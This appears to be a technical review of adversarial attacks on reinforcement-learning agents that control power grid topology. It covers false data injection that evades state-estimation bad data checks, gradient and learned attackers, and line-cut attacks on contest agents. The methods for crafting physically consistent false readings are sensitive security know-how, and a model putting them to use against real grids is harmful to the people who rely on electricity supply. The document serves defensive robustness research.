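
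## False readings and the control room's data checks

Grid2Op passes falsified readings straight to the agent. A real control room first compares its readings with each other and with the physics of the grid, so an attack that works in the simulator might set off an alarm in practice. Two studies tested topology agents against false readings. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Topology Optimization*, built perturbations to minimise an agent's performance. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2023, online 2022), in *Physics-Constrained Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based SCOPF*, also required the false readings to obey the nonlinear power flow equations.

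### How bad data detection works

Meters are slightly inaccurate and sometimes fail, so control rooms run a state estimator, a program that looks for the voltages across the grid that best fit all the readings together. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe the usual test for bad data. It takes the gap between each reading and the value that the estimated state implies, known as the residual, and combines the gaps into one number. Weighted by the accuracy of the meters, this is

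J = Σ (zᵢ − ẑᵢ)² / σᵢ²,

where zᵢ is a reading, ẑᵢ its estimated value and σᵢ the typical error of that meter. If J exceeds a threshold, the control room concludes that some of the data are bad. The threshold depends on how many false alarms the operators will accept.

The test needs more readings than unknowns because the surplus readings make contradictions visible. In *Efficient Detection of False Data Injection Attacks on AC State Estimation*, Kumar and Sikdar (2017) used 726 readings to estimate 235 unknown voltages and angles on a 118-substation grid, which left 491 surplus readings.

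In this report's first example, two power stations send a substation 60 and 40 megawatts, and lines A and B carry 70 and 30 megawatts on to the town. The power flowing in must equal the power flowing out. If an attacker lowers the reading for A by 10%, to 63, and changes nothing else, the readings show 100 megawatts going in and 93 coming out.

If each meter is typically accurate to 1 megawatt, the best fit spreads the missing 7 megawatts evenly over the four readings, 1.75 each, and J is 4 × 1.75² = 12.25. With only one balance to check, the threshold for J is 3.84 at a false alarm rate of 5% and 10.83 at 0.1%, so the false reading fails the test at either setting.

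A 5% change to the same reading leaves a gap of 3.5 megawatts and a J of about 3.1, which passes. A 10% change also passes on a line carrying 10 megawatts, where it amounts to 1 megawatt, but on a line carrying 400 megawatts it raises J to 400 and fails. Detection depends on the size of the mismatch relative to the accuracy of the meters, so no single percentage marks the limit of what the test can catch across a whole grid.

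The estimator also reduces the error from false readings that go undetected. In the example with the 10% change, it would estimate the flow on A at 64.75 megawatts. An agent that received the estimates would get a value that was off by 5.25 megawatts, instead of the 7 the attacker introduced.

### Small changes and consistent changes

A perturbation bound limits each reading separately but doesn't require the readings to be consistent with each other. If the attacker moves each of the four readings at the substation up or down by 10%, there are 16 combinations, and only all up and all down preserve the balance. Two more leave a gap of 2 megawatts, which the meters' ordinary errors could hide. The other twelve leave gaps of 6 to 20 megawatts, and a test with a false alarm rate of 1% would flag them all. An attack guided only by the agent's gradients, like the one on the D3QN agent, uses the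 combination that most disturbs the agent, whether or not it balances. On a full grid, the same readings must balance at every substation at once.

*Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a review of attacks on learned models in power systems, contrasts power readings with images, since most of these attack methods originated in image recognition. Physical laws tie power readings to one another, so altering a single reading makes the whole input an outlier, whereas a single altered pixel can go unnoticed because no such law ties it to its neighbours.

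False readings that balance at each substation can still be detected. Suppose line A reads 60 megawatts and line B reads 40. The total is right, but while the substation is unsplit, the two lines connect the same two points and must carry 70 and 30. They would carry 60 and 40 if the agent had split the substation, so an estimator with the correct switch positions will show that the readings do not match the present topology.

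For A to read 60 megawatts with the substation unsplit, B would have to read about 26, and the readings for the town's demand and the output of both power stations would also have to be about 14% lower. These false readings would be physically consistent, meaning that they describe a state the grid could be in, in this case on a day with less demand, though not its actual state.

In the study by Zeng and colleagues, "nonlinear" refers to effects that this arithmetic leaves out. A line that sends 100 megawatts and delivers 98 loses 2 as heat. If both readings fall by 10%, the apparent loss falls to 1.8, but at the same voltage the true loss would fall to 1.62, because heating grows with the square of the current. The discrepancy is tiny here, but the full alternating-current equations contain many such relations between power, voltage and angle, and a set of readings has to satisfy all of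 them.

Large errors can also go undetected if the false readings are consistent with one another. Liu and colleagues showed that, under a simplified linear model of the grid (the DC model), an attacker who knows the current configuration can introduce errors of any size without raising the residual. On a 300-substation grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker who controlled ten meters could in most cases set one of the estimated quantities to a chosen value. A large change can therefore pass the check when a small one fails, so the percentage is a poor measure of stealth.

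### The claim that changes of up to 10% pass

Tjhay and colleagues adopt the 10% bound for their attacks on the curriculum agent. They justify it with a claim they attribute to Zheng and colleagues, that AC state estimation (which uses the full nonlinear equations) cannot detect perturbations up to this size. The one-line example above shows that this claim does not hold in general.

Coordinated false readings could pass the control room's data checks. Kumar and Sikdar altered the flows, power injection and voltage at one substation together, by between 1% and 10%, in a pattern designed to fit the equations. With the grid fully loaded, the residual was 0.00102 without an attack and 0.00095 with the largest one. The false data fit slightly better than the true data, so a test that looks for large residuals would not detect this attack.

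Kumar and Sikdar proposed a more direct check, which calculates the voltages from the power readings and compares them with the measured voltages. An attack size of only 1% increased the discrepancy about a thousandfold, from roughly 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹, but the readings came from a power flow program with no meter noise. Real meters would normally produce discrepancies many orders of magnitude larger than these. The experiment is good evidence that coordinated changes of 10% can pass the usual test, but it only weakly supports the claim that the new check would catch them in practice.

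Using the state estimator to justify the bound raises another difficulty. Tjhay and colleagues model an attacker who intercepts the agent's input. If that input comes from the estimator, the attacker alters the readings after the test for bad data, so the test's sensitivity is irrelevant. The system would need a second check at the agent's input. If the attacker instead falsifies the meters, the test applies, but the false readings must be consistent to pass it, and a separate 10% limit on each reading does not ensure that.

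Researchers still use size bounds in this way. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (March 2026) attacks an agent that controls voltage on a local distribution grid, and sets the bound at 0.1 to avoid "unrealistic states". The training data vary the loads between 80% and 120% of their baseline, so a load that is 10% off is ordinary by itself, but a combination of such loads can be unrealistic. The results also show that size is an unreliable guide to harm, because an attack that refined its perturbation over several steps lowered the agent's Q-values more than a one-step attack with a perturbation over twice as large.

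Work on state estimation itself uses a stricter standard. *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (2026) requires its test attacks to be consistent with the AC equations, conserve power within the attacked region and keep the residual at each substation within a limit. In a harder version, the false data must also reproduce the normal pattern of residuals. The paper distinguishes these attacks from random noise and simple scaling of the readings, which don't have to meet such conditions.

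### The attack on topology agents and its timing

Zheng and colleagues tested their method in simulations of topology optimisation on the 14-bus system and the IEEE 118-bus system. They report in the abstract that attacks and noisy data significantly degraded the agents' performance, especially when one of the proposed vulnerability indices was abnormal. The abstract does not name the agents or give figures.

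The review by Zhang and colleagues describes the attack as a bounded perturbation made with a single sign step, and reports a 32.1% loss of performance under what it calls the critical perturbation. The attack might also leave the network "isolated", which would mean game over in Grid2Op. The review does not break the loss down by grid or by agent. The 32.1% figure is also hard to compare with the D3QN agent's loss of survival time, because a controller can lose reward through heavier line loadings without failing sooner.

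The attack may not be stealthy, given the inputs it falsifies. According to Zhang and colleagues, these include generator output, loads, line flows, line status, thermal limits and timestamps. Control room operators know the time and the limits of their own lines without measuring them. A line is either connected or not, so a status of 0.9 is impossible. If the perturbation really changed these inputs by small amounts, a simple comparison with stored records would expose it before any power flow calculation.

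The more original part of the study is the timing of its attacks. According to the review, the attack acts only when the agent expects a much higher future return from its preferred action than from any alternative. Suppose that on a quiet night an agent values waiting at 10.0 and its best switching action at 9.9. During the evening peak, with a line overloaded, it values the right switch at 10 and every other action at 4 or less. By the agent's own estimate, taking the best switching action instead of waiting at night would lower its expected return by only 0.1, while any mistake at the peak would lower it by at least 6. An attack that requires a gap of 2 would act only at the peak.

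This rule favors harmful attacks over reliable ones. The moments when an error would do the most damage also have the largest gaps between Q-values, so the agent is hardest to mislead then, and a tight bound may rule out success altogether. The rule also depends on the agent's estimates, so it would have passed over any moment when the D3QN agent rated a disastrous action nearly equal to the best one.

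Attacking rarely also lowers the risk of detection, because every falsified observation could be caught. If a check had a 20% chance of catching each one, an attack on three steps would go unnoticed about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), while an attack on all 288 steps of a day would almost certainly be detected. The operator can use the gap too. The agent's software can calculate it at every step, even when there is no attack, and could trigger a second check of the readings or refer the decision to a person whenever much depends on a single choice.

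Zhang and colleagues also give formulas for two indices of damage, abbreviated EPD and EPDR, which they trace to Zheng and colleagues and which the study by Zeng and colleagues used as well. EPD measures the loss of reward and EPDR the loss as a share of the original reward:

EPDR = (1/M) Σ πᵢ · (1 − R′ᵢ / Rᵢ).

M is the number of states considered, πᵢ is the probability of the i-th abnormal state, and Rᵢ and R′ᵢ are the rewards before and after the attack. If the probabilities add up to 1, the formula as printed averages twice. With 100 equally likely states that each lose half their reward, it gives 0.5% instead of the expected 50%. Either the πᵢ are separate probabilities that need not add up to 1, or the factor 1/M is a mistake. The ratio also becomes unstable when the original reward is close to zero. It is unclear whether the 32.1% comes from this formula, which is another reason not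 to read it as a blackout rate.

### Attacks with physically consistent readings

Zeng and colleagues started from an objection that the previous attacks leave unanswered. As Zeng, the first author, summarises it, false readings are stealthy, meaning they pass bad data detection, only when they follow the physical constraints of the power system. The "SCOPF" in the paper's title stands for security-constrained optimal power flow, the task of running a grid cheaply while keeping it within its limits even if a component fails. The team attacked winning models from the L2RPN contests at IJCNN 2019, WCCI 2020 and NeurIPS 2020, probably including KAIST and PARL.

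Unlike the D3QN agent, these controllers were strong without the attack, so poor baseline performance cannot explain its effect.

According to a review by Zhang and colleagues, three of whom also worked on this study, the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that misleads the agent while meeting the conditions on power balance, power limits and bad data detection. The attack covers line currents and the active and reactive power at generators, loads and lines. Reactive power is the part that oscillates between the grid and its equipment without delivering energy, and it strongly affects voltage. Zhang and colleagues count the study among the few that assume an attacker with limited capabilities. Performance fell by more than 10%.

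The review gives no separate figures for the three contests, and "more than 10%" could describe quite different outcomes. The 2019 scoring gave zero for any scenario that ended in a game over. An agent could therefore lose about a tenth of its score by letting the grid black out in one of ten scenarios and handling the other nine perfectly, or by avoiding blackouts in all ten but leaving less spare capacity on the lines.

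This figure is about two thirds lower than the 32.1% in the study by Zheng and colleagues, but the agents, grids and scoring differ too much to attribute the gap to the physics. For the same agent, size bound and objective, adding constraints can never increase the harm the best possible attack can do at a given step, because every reading that satisfies the constraints was already available without them. Results from attacks with only a size bound are therefore an upper limit on what a stealthy attack of the same size could do to the agent's immediate choice, but they give no limit for larger stealthy attacks.

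The closest evidence on how far the constraints protect an agent comes from a different task, classifying whether a grid is secure. Zhang and colleagues describe tests in which classifiers were more robust when perturbations had to preserve power balance, stay within power limits and go undetected. At some operating points, no perturbation met all the conditions. A study by Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, also covered in the review, found a smaller effect. Requiring power balance changed the range of safe inputs at some operating points, but made no difference once the limits on generation and load were in place.

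Requiring readings to be consistent plausibly helps an agent too. A neural network is most erratic on inputs unlike its training data, and Grid2Op supplies only consistent observations during training, so readings that break the laws of physics are unfamiliar to the agent. An attacker limited to consistent readings has to find a realistic state in which the agent chooses badly, or one in which its sensible response would be wrong for the real grid. The drop of more than 10% suggests that such states exist for winning agents.

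### Checks that a consistent attack still faces

A control room can still detect false readings that pass the residual test, because some of the values it relies on are not measurements. Hug and Giampapa (2012), in *Vulnerability Assessment of AC State Estimation*, count substations with no generator or load among a grid's inherent strengths. No power enters or leaves the grid there, so the control room knows without a meter that the line flows sum to zero.

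Data checks can also compare readings over time. Demand and generation usually change gradually from one step to the next, whereas a perturbation that starts suddenly makes many readings jump together. Gu, Jirutitijaroen and Motani (2015) track how measurements vary in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in AC State Estimation*. An attack that strikes only at selected moments has fewer falsified readings to hide, but it switches on and off more often, which can cause more of these jumps.

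Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in AC State Estimation*, estimate the grid's state from secured phasor measurement units, sensors that record voltage and its angle directly. They use this estimate to calculate what the ordinary meters should report, then compare that with the readings that arrive. The comparison can expose false readings even when they are perfectly consistent with each other. The protection depends on the attacker being unable to reach the secured sensors.

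The attacker also needs to know the grid's current configuration, which Liu and colleagues call a strong requirement because maintenance and outages change it frequently and normally only the control centre has it. Topology agents make this harder because the equations that the readings must satisfy change each time the agent splits or rejoins a substation. A successful attack that causes a switch therefore changes the equations for the attacker's next false readings. If the attacker missed the switch, those readings would fit the old topology and the mismatch would show up in the residuals.

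## Three kinds of false readings against the curriculum agent

In a study published in April 2025, Tjhay and colleagues attacked the curriculum agent in two ways. It kept more than 90% of its reward and survival time when they made small, calculated changes to its readings at every step. A program that had learned which readings to falsify, and when, reduced both to less than 30%.

The tests used the 14-substation grid and 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps (28 days) each. The agent came from a line of competition entries and could keep a grid running, unlike the D3QN agent, which failed within an hour and a half even on correct readings.

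### Random faults, calculated changes and a learned attacker

The first disturbance imitates natural faults, such as a broken meter or a bad data link. It occurs at random and lasts about six steps, or half an hour. If a fault hides an overload for that long, the grid can lose a line before the correct reading returns. But most random faults won't hide an overload, because they would have to lower the overloaded line's reading during the overload.

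The second disturbance is the query-based gradient attack already used on the D3QN agent, here changing each reading by at most 10%. It falsifies the readings at every step. Its calculation covers only the agent's next choice, not the effect of that choice on the grid.

The third kind comes from a program trained by reinforcement learning to make the agent perform badly. At each step, the program decides whether to interfere and which readings to falsify. Because it learns from the later effects of its choices, it can discover strategies that a one-step calculation would miss, such as waiting for the evening peak or hiding the same overload until the line trips. It needs many practice episodes against the agent, but these are easy to run in the simulator.

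### How the study measures robustness

Most of the measures compare two runs of the same scenario, one with correct readings and one with false readings. In simplified notation, if R and T are the total reward and the number of steps survived with correct readings, and R′ and T′ are the same quantities under attack, then

reward lost = 1 − R′ / R

survival = T′ / T.

A further measure counts how often the false readings change the agent's decision:

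changed actions per 1,000 steps = (1,000 / T′) · Σ 1[a′ₜ ≠ aₜ].

Here a′ₜ is the action the agent chooses at step t, aₜ is the action it would have chosen from the true readings at that step, and the bracket equals 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

Suppose an agent normally survives 8,000 steps and earns 80,000 points. Under attack, it survives 2,000 steps and earns 16,000 points, and the attack changes 100 of its choices. The agent has lost 80% of its reward and survived 25% as long as normal, with 50 changed choices per 1,000 steps. Its reward per step has fallen from 10 points to 8, so the shorter episode accounts for most of the lost reward but not all.

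Tjhay and colleagues also measure how similar the new action is to the original one. For two arrangements of the same substation, a simple score is the share of elements that both place on the same busbar:

similarity = matching elements / all elements.

This kind of score can be a poor guide to harm. In the earlier example with two generators and three lines at one substation, one split kept every line at 80% of its limit, while the other put the large generator on a single line and ended the episode. The two splits differ only in the position of one line, so four of the five elements match, a similarity of 80%. The harmless split matches the unsplit substation in only three elements, a similarity of 60%. An attack that made the agent choose the disastrous split instead of the harmless one would therefore look milder than an attack that made it choose the harmless split instead of doing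 nothing.

### What counts as recovery

The study separates robustness, meaning how little performance drops under a disturbance, from resilience, meaning how well the agent recovers from the drop. If rₜ and r′ₜ are the rewards at step t without and with the attack, the recovery time after a disturbance at step t₀ can be written as

τ = the smallest k > 0 for which rₜ₀₊ₖ − r′ₜ₀₊ₖ ≤ δ, once the reward has dropped,

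where δ is a small tolerance. Replacing the difference in reward with the difference between the two grid states gives a recovery time for the grid itself.

The two times can differ widely. The harmless split leaves every line at 80%, so a reward based on line loading does not fall, but the topology differs from that of the undisturbed run until the agent reverses the split. A slow return to the original state can therefore mean that the agent has found another workable topology.

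Tjhay and colleagues report that the grid state took 1,057 steps, or about three days and 16 hours, to recover under the learned attacker. Survival was below 30%, so the attacked episodes lasted fewer than 2,420 steps on average, and recovery took more than two fifths of a typical episode.

That figure depends on more than the agent's ability to repair the grid. If the attack continued throughout the 1,057 steps, it would change 56 more of the agent's choices at its average rate, and each change could push the grid away from its undisturbed state again. The recovery time would then partly measure the attacker's persistence. Blackouts also distort the figure, because an episode that fails before the grid recovers has no recovery time, and averaging only the remaining episodes makes the agent look more resilient than it was.

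A better test of resilience would stop the attack at a fixed step, let the agent continue on correct readings, and record how many grids recover and how long they take.

### A thirtyfold difference in changed actions

The table compares the two attacks. The second row converts the rate of changed actions into time between them.

| Measure | Gradient attack | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Changed actions per 1,000 steps | 1.7 | 53.4 |
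| Average time between changed actions | 49 hours | 94 minutes |
| Reward retained | above 90% | below 30% |
| Survival | above 90% | below 30% |

The learned attacker also cut the reward per action to below 30% of its normal value. Unlike total reward, this figure does not fall just because an episode ends early, so the attack worsened the agent's decisions while the grid was still running.

Thirty-five episodes are a small sample, given that *Learning to Run Power Networks* reports 1,004 month-long scenarios available for the 14-substation grid, but they are enough to establish the contrast. If survival in each episode lies between 0% and 100%, the gap of at least 60 percentage points is more than six standard errors, even with the largest possible spread of results. Small differences between disturbances would be much less certain, and testing one agent on one grid cannot show how another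 agent would do, however many episodes are run.

It is less clear whether the attacked agent was still better than no agent. The do-nothing agent survived about 10% and 21% of the steps in the two earlier comparisons on this grid. The attacked agent survived less than 30%, which could be slightly above these figures or below them. Running a do-nothing agent through the same 35 scenarios would show which survives longer.

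The results also don't show whether the learned attacker chose more damaging moments or simply changed more of the agent's actions. A rate of 1.7 changed actions per 1,000 steps adds up to about 14 over a full month, while the learned attacker changed up to about 130 before the average episode ended. It therefore changed up to roughly nine times as many actions per episode and caused at least seven times the loss of survival, so the number of changed actions alone could explain the difference.

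### Why the gradient attack did so little

The gradient attack falsified readings at every step, but the agent chose the same action 998 times out of 1,000. This is probably partly because many competition agents follow a rule that keeps them idle when loadings are low, so changing how they rank actions has no effect at those times.

This makes the rate of changed actions hard to interpret. If an agent is active, with a real decision to make, at only 20 of every 1,000 steps, 1.7 changed actions are 8.5% of its active steps, but if it is active at 200, they are less than 1%. Reporting changed actions separately for idle and active steps would show how easily the attack misleads the agent when its decisions matter.

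The gradient attack is also unlikely to target the idle rule, because it estimates how the readings affect the neural network's output, and the rule sits outside the network and compares line loadings with a threshold. The learned attacker can find the rule by trial and error. If one high reading triggers the agent at night and the agent then makes a bad switch, the attacker receives a reward and learns to repeat the attack.

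There may also be a simpler explanation. The gradient attack is described as minimising its objective, but the printed algorithm moves positive readings up the gradient, which increases the objective. If the code does the same, the attack changed those readings in the wrong direction.

In the earlier example with two lines, the attacker overturned the agent's choice by raising line A's loading and lowering line B's, each by 0.05. Reversing both changes would put A at 0.75 and B at 0.65, and would make the agent more certain of its original choice by increasing the lead of waiting over splitting from 0.20 to 0.45.

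The mistake may be only in the printed algorithm. But until a rerun with the correct sign confirms the result, the figures above 90% are weak evidence that the agent can withstand the worst possible changes within 10%.

### Zeros and very large values

The learned attacker had more freedom than the gradient attack. Tjhay and colleagues let it set readings to zero or to very large values, so its success does not show what an attacker could achieve within a 10% limit.

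An attacker who can change readings by at most 10% can hide only slight overloads, and can activate the agent only when a line is already close to the activation threshold. An attacker who can set readings to zero can hide any overload, and one who can set them to very large values can activate the agent even when every line is loaded to only 30%. Such values also lie far outside the agent's training data.

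The two attacks therefore differ both in how they choose false readings and in which values they may use. Separating these effects would take four experiments:

| How the attacker chooses | Within 10% | Zeros and very large values allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient | 1.7 changed actions per 1,000 steps | missing |
| Learned by trial and error | missing | 53.4 changed actions per 1,000 steps |

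If the learned attacker still brought survival below 30% with its changes limited to 10%, small false readings would be a serious threat to this agent. If it did not, the size of the changes would explain most of the damage. A third control, which sets randomly chosen readings to zero, would show whether the attacker needs to learn anything.

Control rooms can catch large falsifications much more easily than small ones. In the earlier substation example, setting the reading for line A to zero would raise the bad data score J to 4 × 17.5² = 1,225, far above the threshold of 10.83.

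If the agent receives its data after that test, even a very simple check at its input would remove the crudest false readings, since a line that is switched on and supplying a town should not show zero flow, and no line can carry a hundred times its limit. The check would also limit the attacker to the range in which the learned attack has not been tested separately.

### The readings the agent depended on

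In the tests, the agent was sensitive to line flow readings and to the load reading at substation 9. The sensitivity to line flows is easy to understand, because they are an agent's most direct measure of congestion and determine both whether it needs to act and which line it should relieve.

The load at substation 9 is a less obvious weak point. A load reading does not directly show that a line is overloaded, so the agent may have learned to use this one as a sign of something else, such as the time of day or demand across the whole grid. That would work well on unaltered data, where loads tend to rise and fall together, but fail when an attacker changes one load alone. The study's results are consistent with this explanation but do not test it. A further experiment could change all the loads by the same percentage and check whether the agent remains as sensitive.

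A ranking of sensitive readings is useful to a defender even if the attack that produced it is unrealistic. The operator could add a second meter at substation 9 or compare the reported load with the line flows into the substation. Retraining the agent could also reduce its reliance on one reading, but the operator would then need to repeat the ranking, because the new agent may depend on different readings.

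### The dispatcher as a safeguard

Tjhay and colleagues envisage a control room where a human dispatcher reviews the agent's advice before anything changes on the grid. The simulated tests, with up to 282,240 steps for each disturbance, had no dispatcher, so every choice the agent made took effect. A dispatcher could prevent some of the blackouts reflected in the survival figures.

The number depends partly on what the dispatcher can see. If the attacker changes only the copy of the data that goes to the agent, the dispatcher's screens remain correct, and a recommendation to split a substation while every line is at 30% of its limit would look pointless. If the attacker falsifies the data before they reach both the agent and the screens, the same recommendation might look like a sensible response to an overload.

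Missing advice is harder to catch. When a false reading hides a real overload, the agent makes no recommendation for the dispatcher to reject. The ordinary overload alarm then has to warn the dispatcher, which it can do only if the data it uses is correct.

The learned attack would also create more work for the dispatcher. At the rates in the study, it would change about 15 of the agent's choices a day, while the gradient attack would change one every two days. If the dispatcher caught nine out of ten, about three bad choices would still get through every two days under the learned attack, and one every 20 days under the gradient attack.

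Nine out of ten may also be too optimistic for subtle mistakes. Nobody can tell by looking which of two nearly identical substation arrangements will overload the grid. LF Energy's *AINETUS*, the project page of an open-source assistant for grid operators, notes that AI recommendations are often opaque and therefore hard for operators to evaluate. A power-flow simulation would be a stronger safeguard than the dispatcher's judgement alone, provided it starts from independently obtained readings.

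### What the EU AI Act requires

Tjhay and colleagues developed their measures with Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act in mind, which requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15 covers both accidental errors and faults, which the random disturbance imitates, and deliberate attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err.

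The article sets no limit on how much reward a grid agent may lose or how long it may take to recover. Keeping 90% of its reward under attack therefore does not prove that an agent complies, and the figure would mean little if the missing 10% came from blackouts. Tjhay and colleagues criticise the Act for lacking detailed assessment methods, but the *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has an annex of metrics and test methods.

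The requirement does not yet apply. The Act classes AI systems used as safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk, and the rules for these systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed that date to 2 December 2027, citing delays in preparing the technical standards. An agent that enters service before the new date will generally be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

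The same law changes the definition of a safety component, which matters for an agent that only gives advice. The definition no longer covers systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or performance optimisation, but it does cover any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

The developer of a grid assistant could argue that the tool only helps the dispatcher save money. That argument is weaker if the tool recommends how to prevent a cascade, because preventing danger is then part of its purpose. The argument also depends on the dispatcher being able to reject bad advice in time. If dispatchers begin to follow the agent routinely, a wrong recommendation could endanger people even though a human formally approved it.

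A high-risk system that meets certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital components, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This does not apply to the robustness requirements, so a developer would still have to deal with faulty meters and other accidental errors.

### What followed in the AI4REALNET project

The study is part of AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. Bessa coordinates the project, which runs until March 2027 and has since built the study's approach into a wider evaluation programme. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a progress report on the EU's research portal that covers the year to September 2025, the programme has 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. It includes software that simulates cyberattacks and failures in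 each of the three fields, and it measures recovery as well as the initial loss. Under AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols*, two validation campaigns are to produce the results.

The project has published little else on falsified grid readings. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a list of the project's output from May 2026, includes the paper by Tjhay and colleagues but no other study devoted to such attacks. The missing experiments with the learned attacker would fit well into the validation campaigns.

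The project's software has moved towards assisting operators. Bessa's February 2026 presentation, *AINETUS*, describes a package that combines reinforcement learning agents with uncertainty estimates and a function that predicts when an agent will fail. These predictions could warn the dispatcher when to distrust the agent's advice. The predictor would need its own test under attack, because it may not give a warning if it receives the same falsified readings as the agent.

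The project's 2026 grid competition used line cuts. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, describe an entry that completed 189 of 208 final test scenarios on the 118-substation grid. The entry, which has no learned decision rule, generates candidate actions by calculation, simulates each over the next ten minutes, and picks the one with the lowest expected cost.

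This controller has no trained policy network, so an attack that uses such a network's gradients can't be applied to it, but it still relies on its readings. Its simulations start from the observation, and part of its optimisation infers each line's limit in megawatts by dividing the observed flow by the observed loading. A line that carries 70 megawatts at a loading of 1.08 has a limit of about 65 megawatts. If the loading reads 10% too low and the flow is correct, the inferred limit rises to about 72 megawatts, and the overload disappears from the calculation.

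## Attacks that cut lines: the KAIST, PARL and NANYANG agents

In October 2021, Pan and colleagues attacked several competition agents by disconnecting lines in the simulated grid. The agents still received accurate readings, so they could see every outage. On the 36-substation grid, a trained attacker reduced the KAIST agent's survival from 738 steps to 35 and PARL's from 864 to 7. These tests are the main evidence on which competition agents fail soonest, because none of the studies of false readings compares figures for named agents.

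### How the attacker learns what to cut

The attacker is itself a reinforcement learning program, trained with PPO. It observes the grid much as the agent does, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. It therefore looks for the cuts that

minimise E[ Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where r(sₜ, aₜ) is the agent's reward at step t. The agent's policy stays fixed while the attacker learns. The agent earns a positive reward at every step while the grid runs and nothing after a blackout, so the surest way to lower the total is to cause a blackout early.

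The attacker must wait 50 steps, or just over four hours, between cuts. It may cut only about a sixth of the lines, or roughly 10 of the 59 on the 36-substation grid. Pan and colleagues also excluded any line whose loss immediately blacked out the grid. The agent therefore has some time to respond to each cut, though a good response may not exist. Pan and colleagues do not state how long a cut line stays out of service.

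Pan and colleagues call this a white-box attack, although the attacker only needs to run the agent many times and observe the effect on the grid. Its advantage over a black-box attacker is that it practises on the same agent it will attack.

### Survival under random and learned cuts

The tests used ten scenarios of up to 864 steps (three days) and three trials. Two simpler attackers served as comparisons. One picks a line at random, and the other picks at random but favours lines that carry more power. The table gives the average number of steps before a blackout.

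| Cuts | KAIST, 14 substations | KAIST, 36 substations | PARL, 36 substations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| Random | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| Random, favouring loaded lines | 322 | 44 | 155 |
| Learned | 160 | 35 | 7 |

On the 36-substation grid, KAIST does badly against every attacker. Random cuts shorten its survival by 683 steps, and a trained attacker shortens it by only 20 more, about two standard errors. The trained attacker removes 9 more steps than cuts that favour loaded lines, a difference that could be chance. Training the attacker matters more on the 14-substation grid, where learned cuts reduce survival time to less than half of what it is under random cuts, and it matters most against PARL.

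PARL's seven steps last 35 minutes. An attacker that has to wait four hours between cuts can make only one in that time, so a single cut must have ended nearly every episode. Pan and colleagues report that one cut was enough in most runs of the learned attacker.

PARL's collapse is surprising because Baidu's team had trained it for a contest with line cuts. Marot and colleagues describe a December scenario from that contest in which the agent lost a heavily used high-voltage line at six in the morning. It kept the grid running over the next four hours with 20 actions, some in sequences of three to five that human operators would find hard to analyse. It failed after a later cut that a human could probably have handled. An agent with such uneven skills can do well against random cuts and still fail quickly against an attacker that has searched for the cut it handles worst.

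PARL had also not faced such frequent attacks before. The contest's opponent cut one line a day for four hours, while Pan and colleagues allowed more than five cuts a day. If their cuts also lasted four hours, at least one line was out almost all the time.

Pan and colleagues warn against comparing the columns in the table because each comes from a different grid, so they don't show that PARL is weaker than KAIST. The two grid versions with 36 substations belong to different contests.

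### Attacks that carry over from one agent to another

For a direct comparison, Pan and colleagues trained one attacker on each of three agents, then tested every attacker against all three agents on the same grid. The figures are again the number of steps the agent survived.

| Attacker trained on | KAIST | NANYANG | D3QN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 790 | 451 | 128 |
| KAIST | 18 | 98 | 27 |
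| NANYANG | 118 | 186 | 27 |
| D3QN | 444 | 409 | 25 |

The attacker trained on KAIST cut NANYANG's survival time by 78% and the D3QN agent's by 79%, though it had not encountered either agent in training. Pan and colleagues conclude that the attacker had learned which lines are critical to the grid, and that an operator can't protect an agent by keeping its code secret.

That conclusion depends on which agent the attacker trains against. The attacker trained against the D3QN agent reduced NANYANG's survival by only 9%. The D3QN agent fails early even when no lines are cut, so an attacker can learn little from it about what would hurt a competent controller.

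Training an attacker on its target did not always produce the most damaging attack either. NANYANG lasted 186 steps against the attacker trained on it and 98 against the one trained on KAIST. The white-box attack therefore does not set an upper limit on the harm, although Pan and colleagues intended it to, because training may not find the most damaging strategy.

The ranking of the agents changes with the attacker. Against the attacker trained on KAIST, NANYANG lasts longest and KAIST fails first, even before the D3QN agent. But KAIST is the only one of the three that this attacker was trained on. Against the attacker trained on the D3QN agent, KAIST lasts longest. Each agent's worst result is 98 steps for NANYANG, 25 for the D3QN agent and 18 for KAIST.

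NANYANG's lead in that worst case is large enough to take seriously, and Pan and colleagues suggest that its combination of two agents may help. The gap between D3QN and KAIST is too small to interpret, because Pan and colleagues report three different figures for KAIST's survival under an attacker trained on it: 35, 18 and 46 steps. Part of the variation comes from the scoring, since the transfer test kept only the lowest of three scores for each attacker.

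The ranking of the agents is much clearer without an attack. On a scale where a do-nothing agent on the undisturbed grid scores 0, KAIST scored 47.9, NANYANG 2.7 and D3QN −80.5. NANYANG did about as well as doing nothing, and D3QN did much worse. KAIST, which won the contest, had a large advantage on the intact grid, but cutting the right line eliminated it.

### A cascade, and an agent that avoided it

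Pan and colleagues illustrate one attack step by step, probably on the 14-substation grid, which they use for their examples. The attacker cuts the line between substations 9 and 10. One step later, the line between substations 4 and 5 is overloaded. The KAIST agent fails to relieve it. By step 6, half an hour after the cut, the overloading has spread to several lines, and a blackout soon follows.

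A second version of KAIST faced the same cut and kept the grid running. It had already distributed the load better by the first step after the cut. Speed matters because, under Grid2Op's default rules, the agent has only two chances to act before an overloaded line trips.

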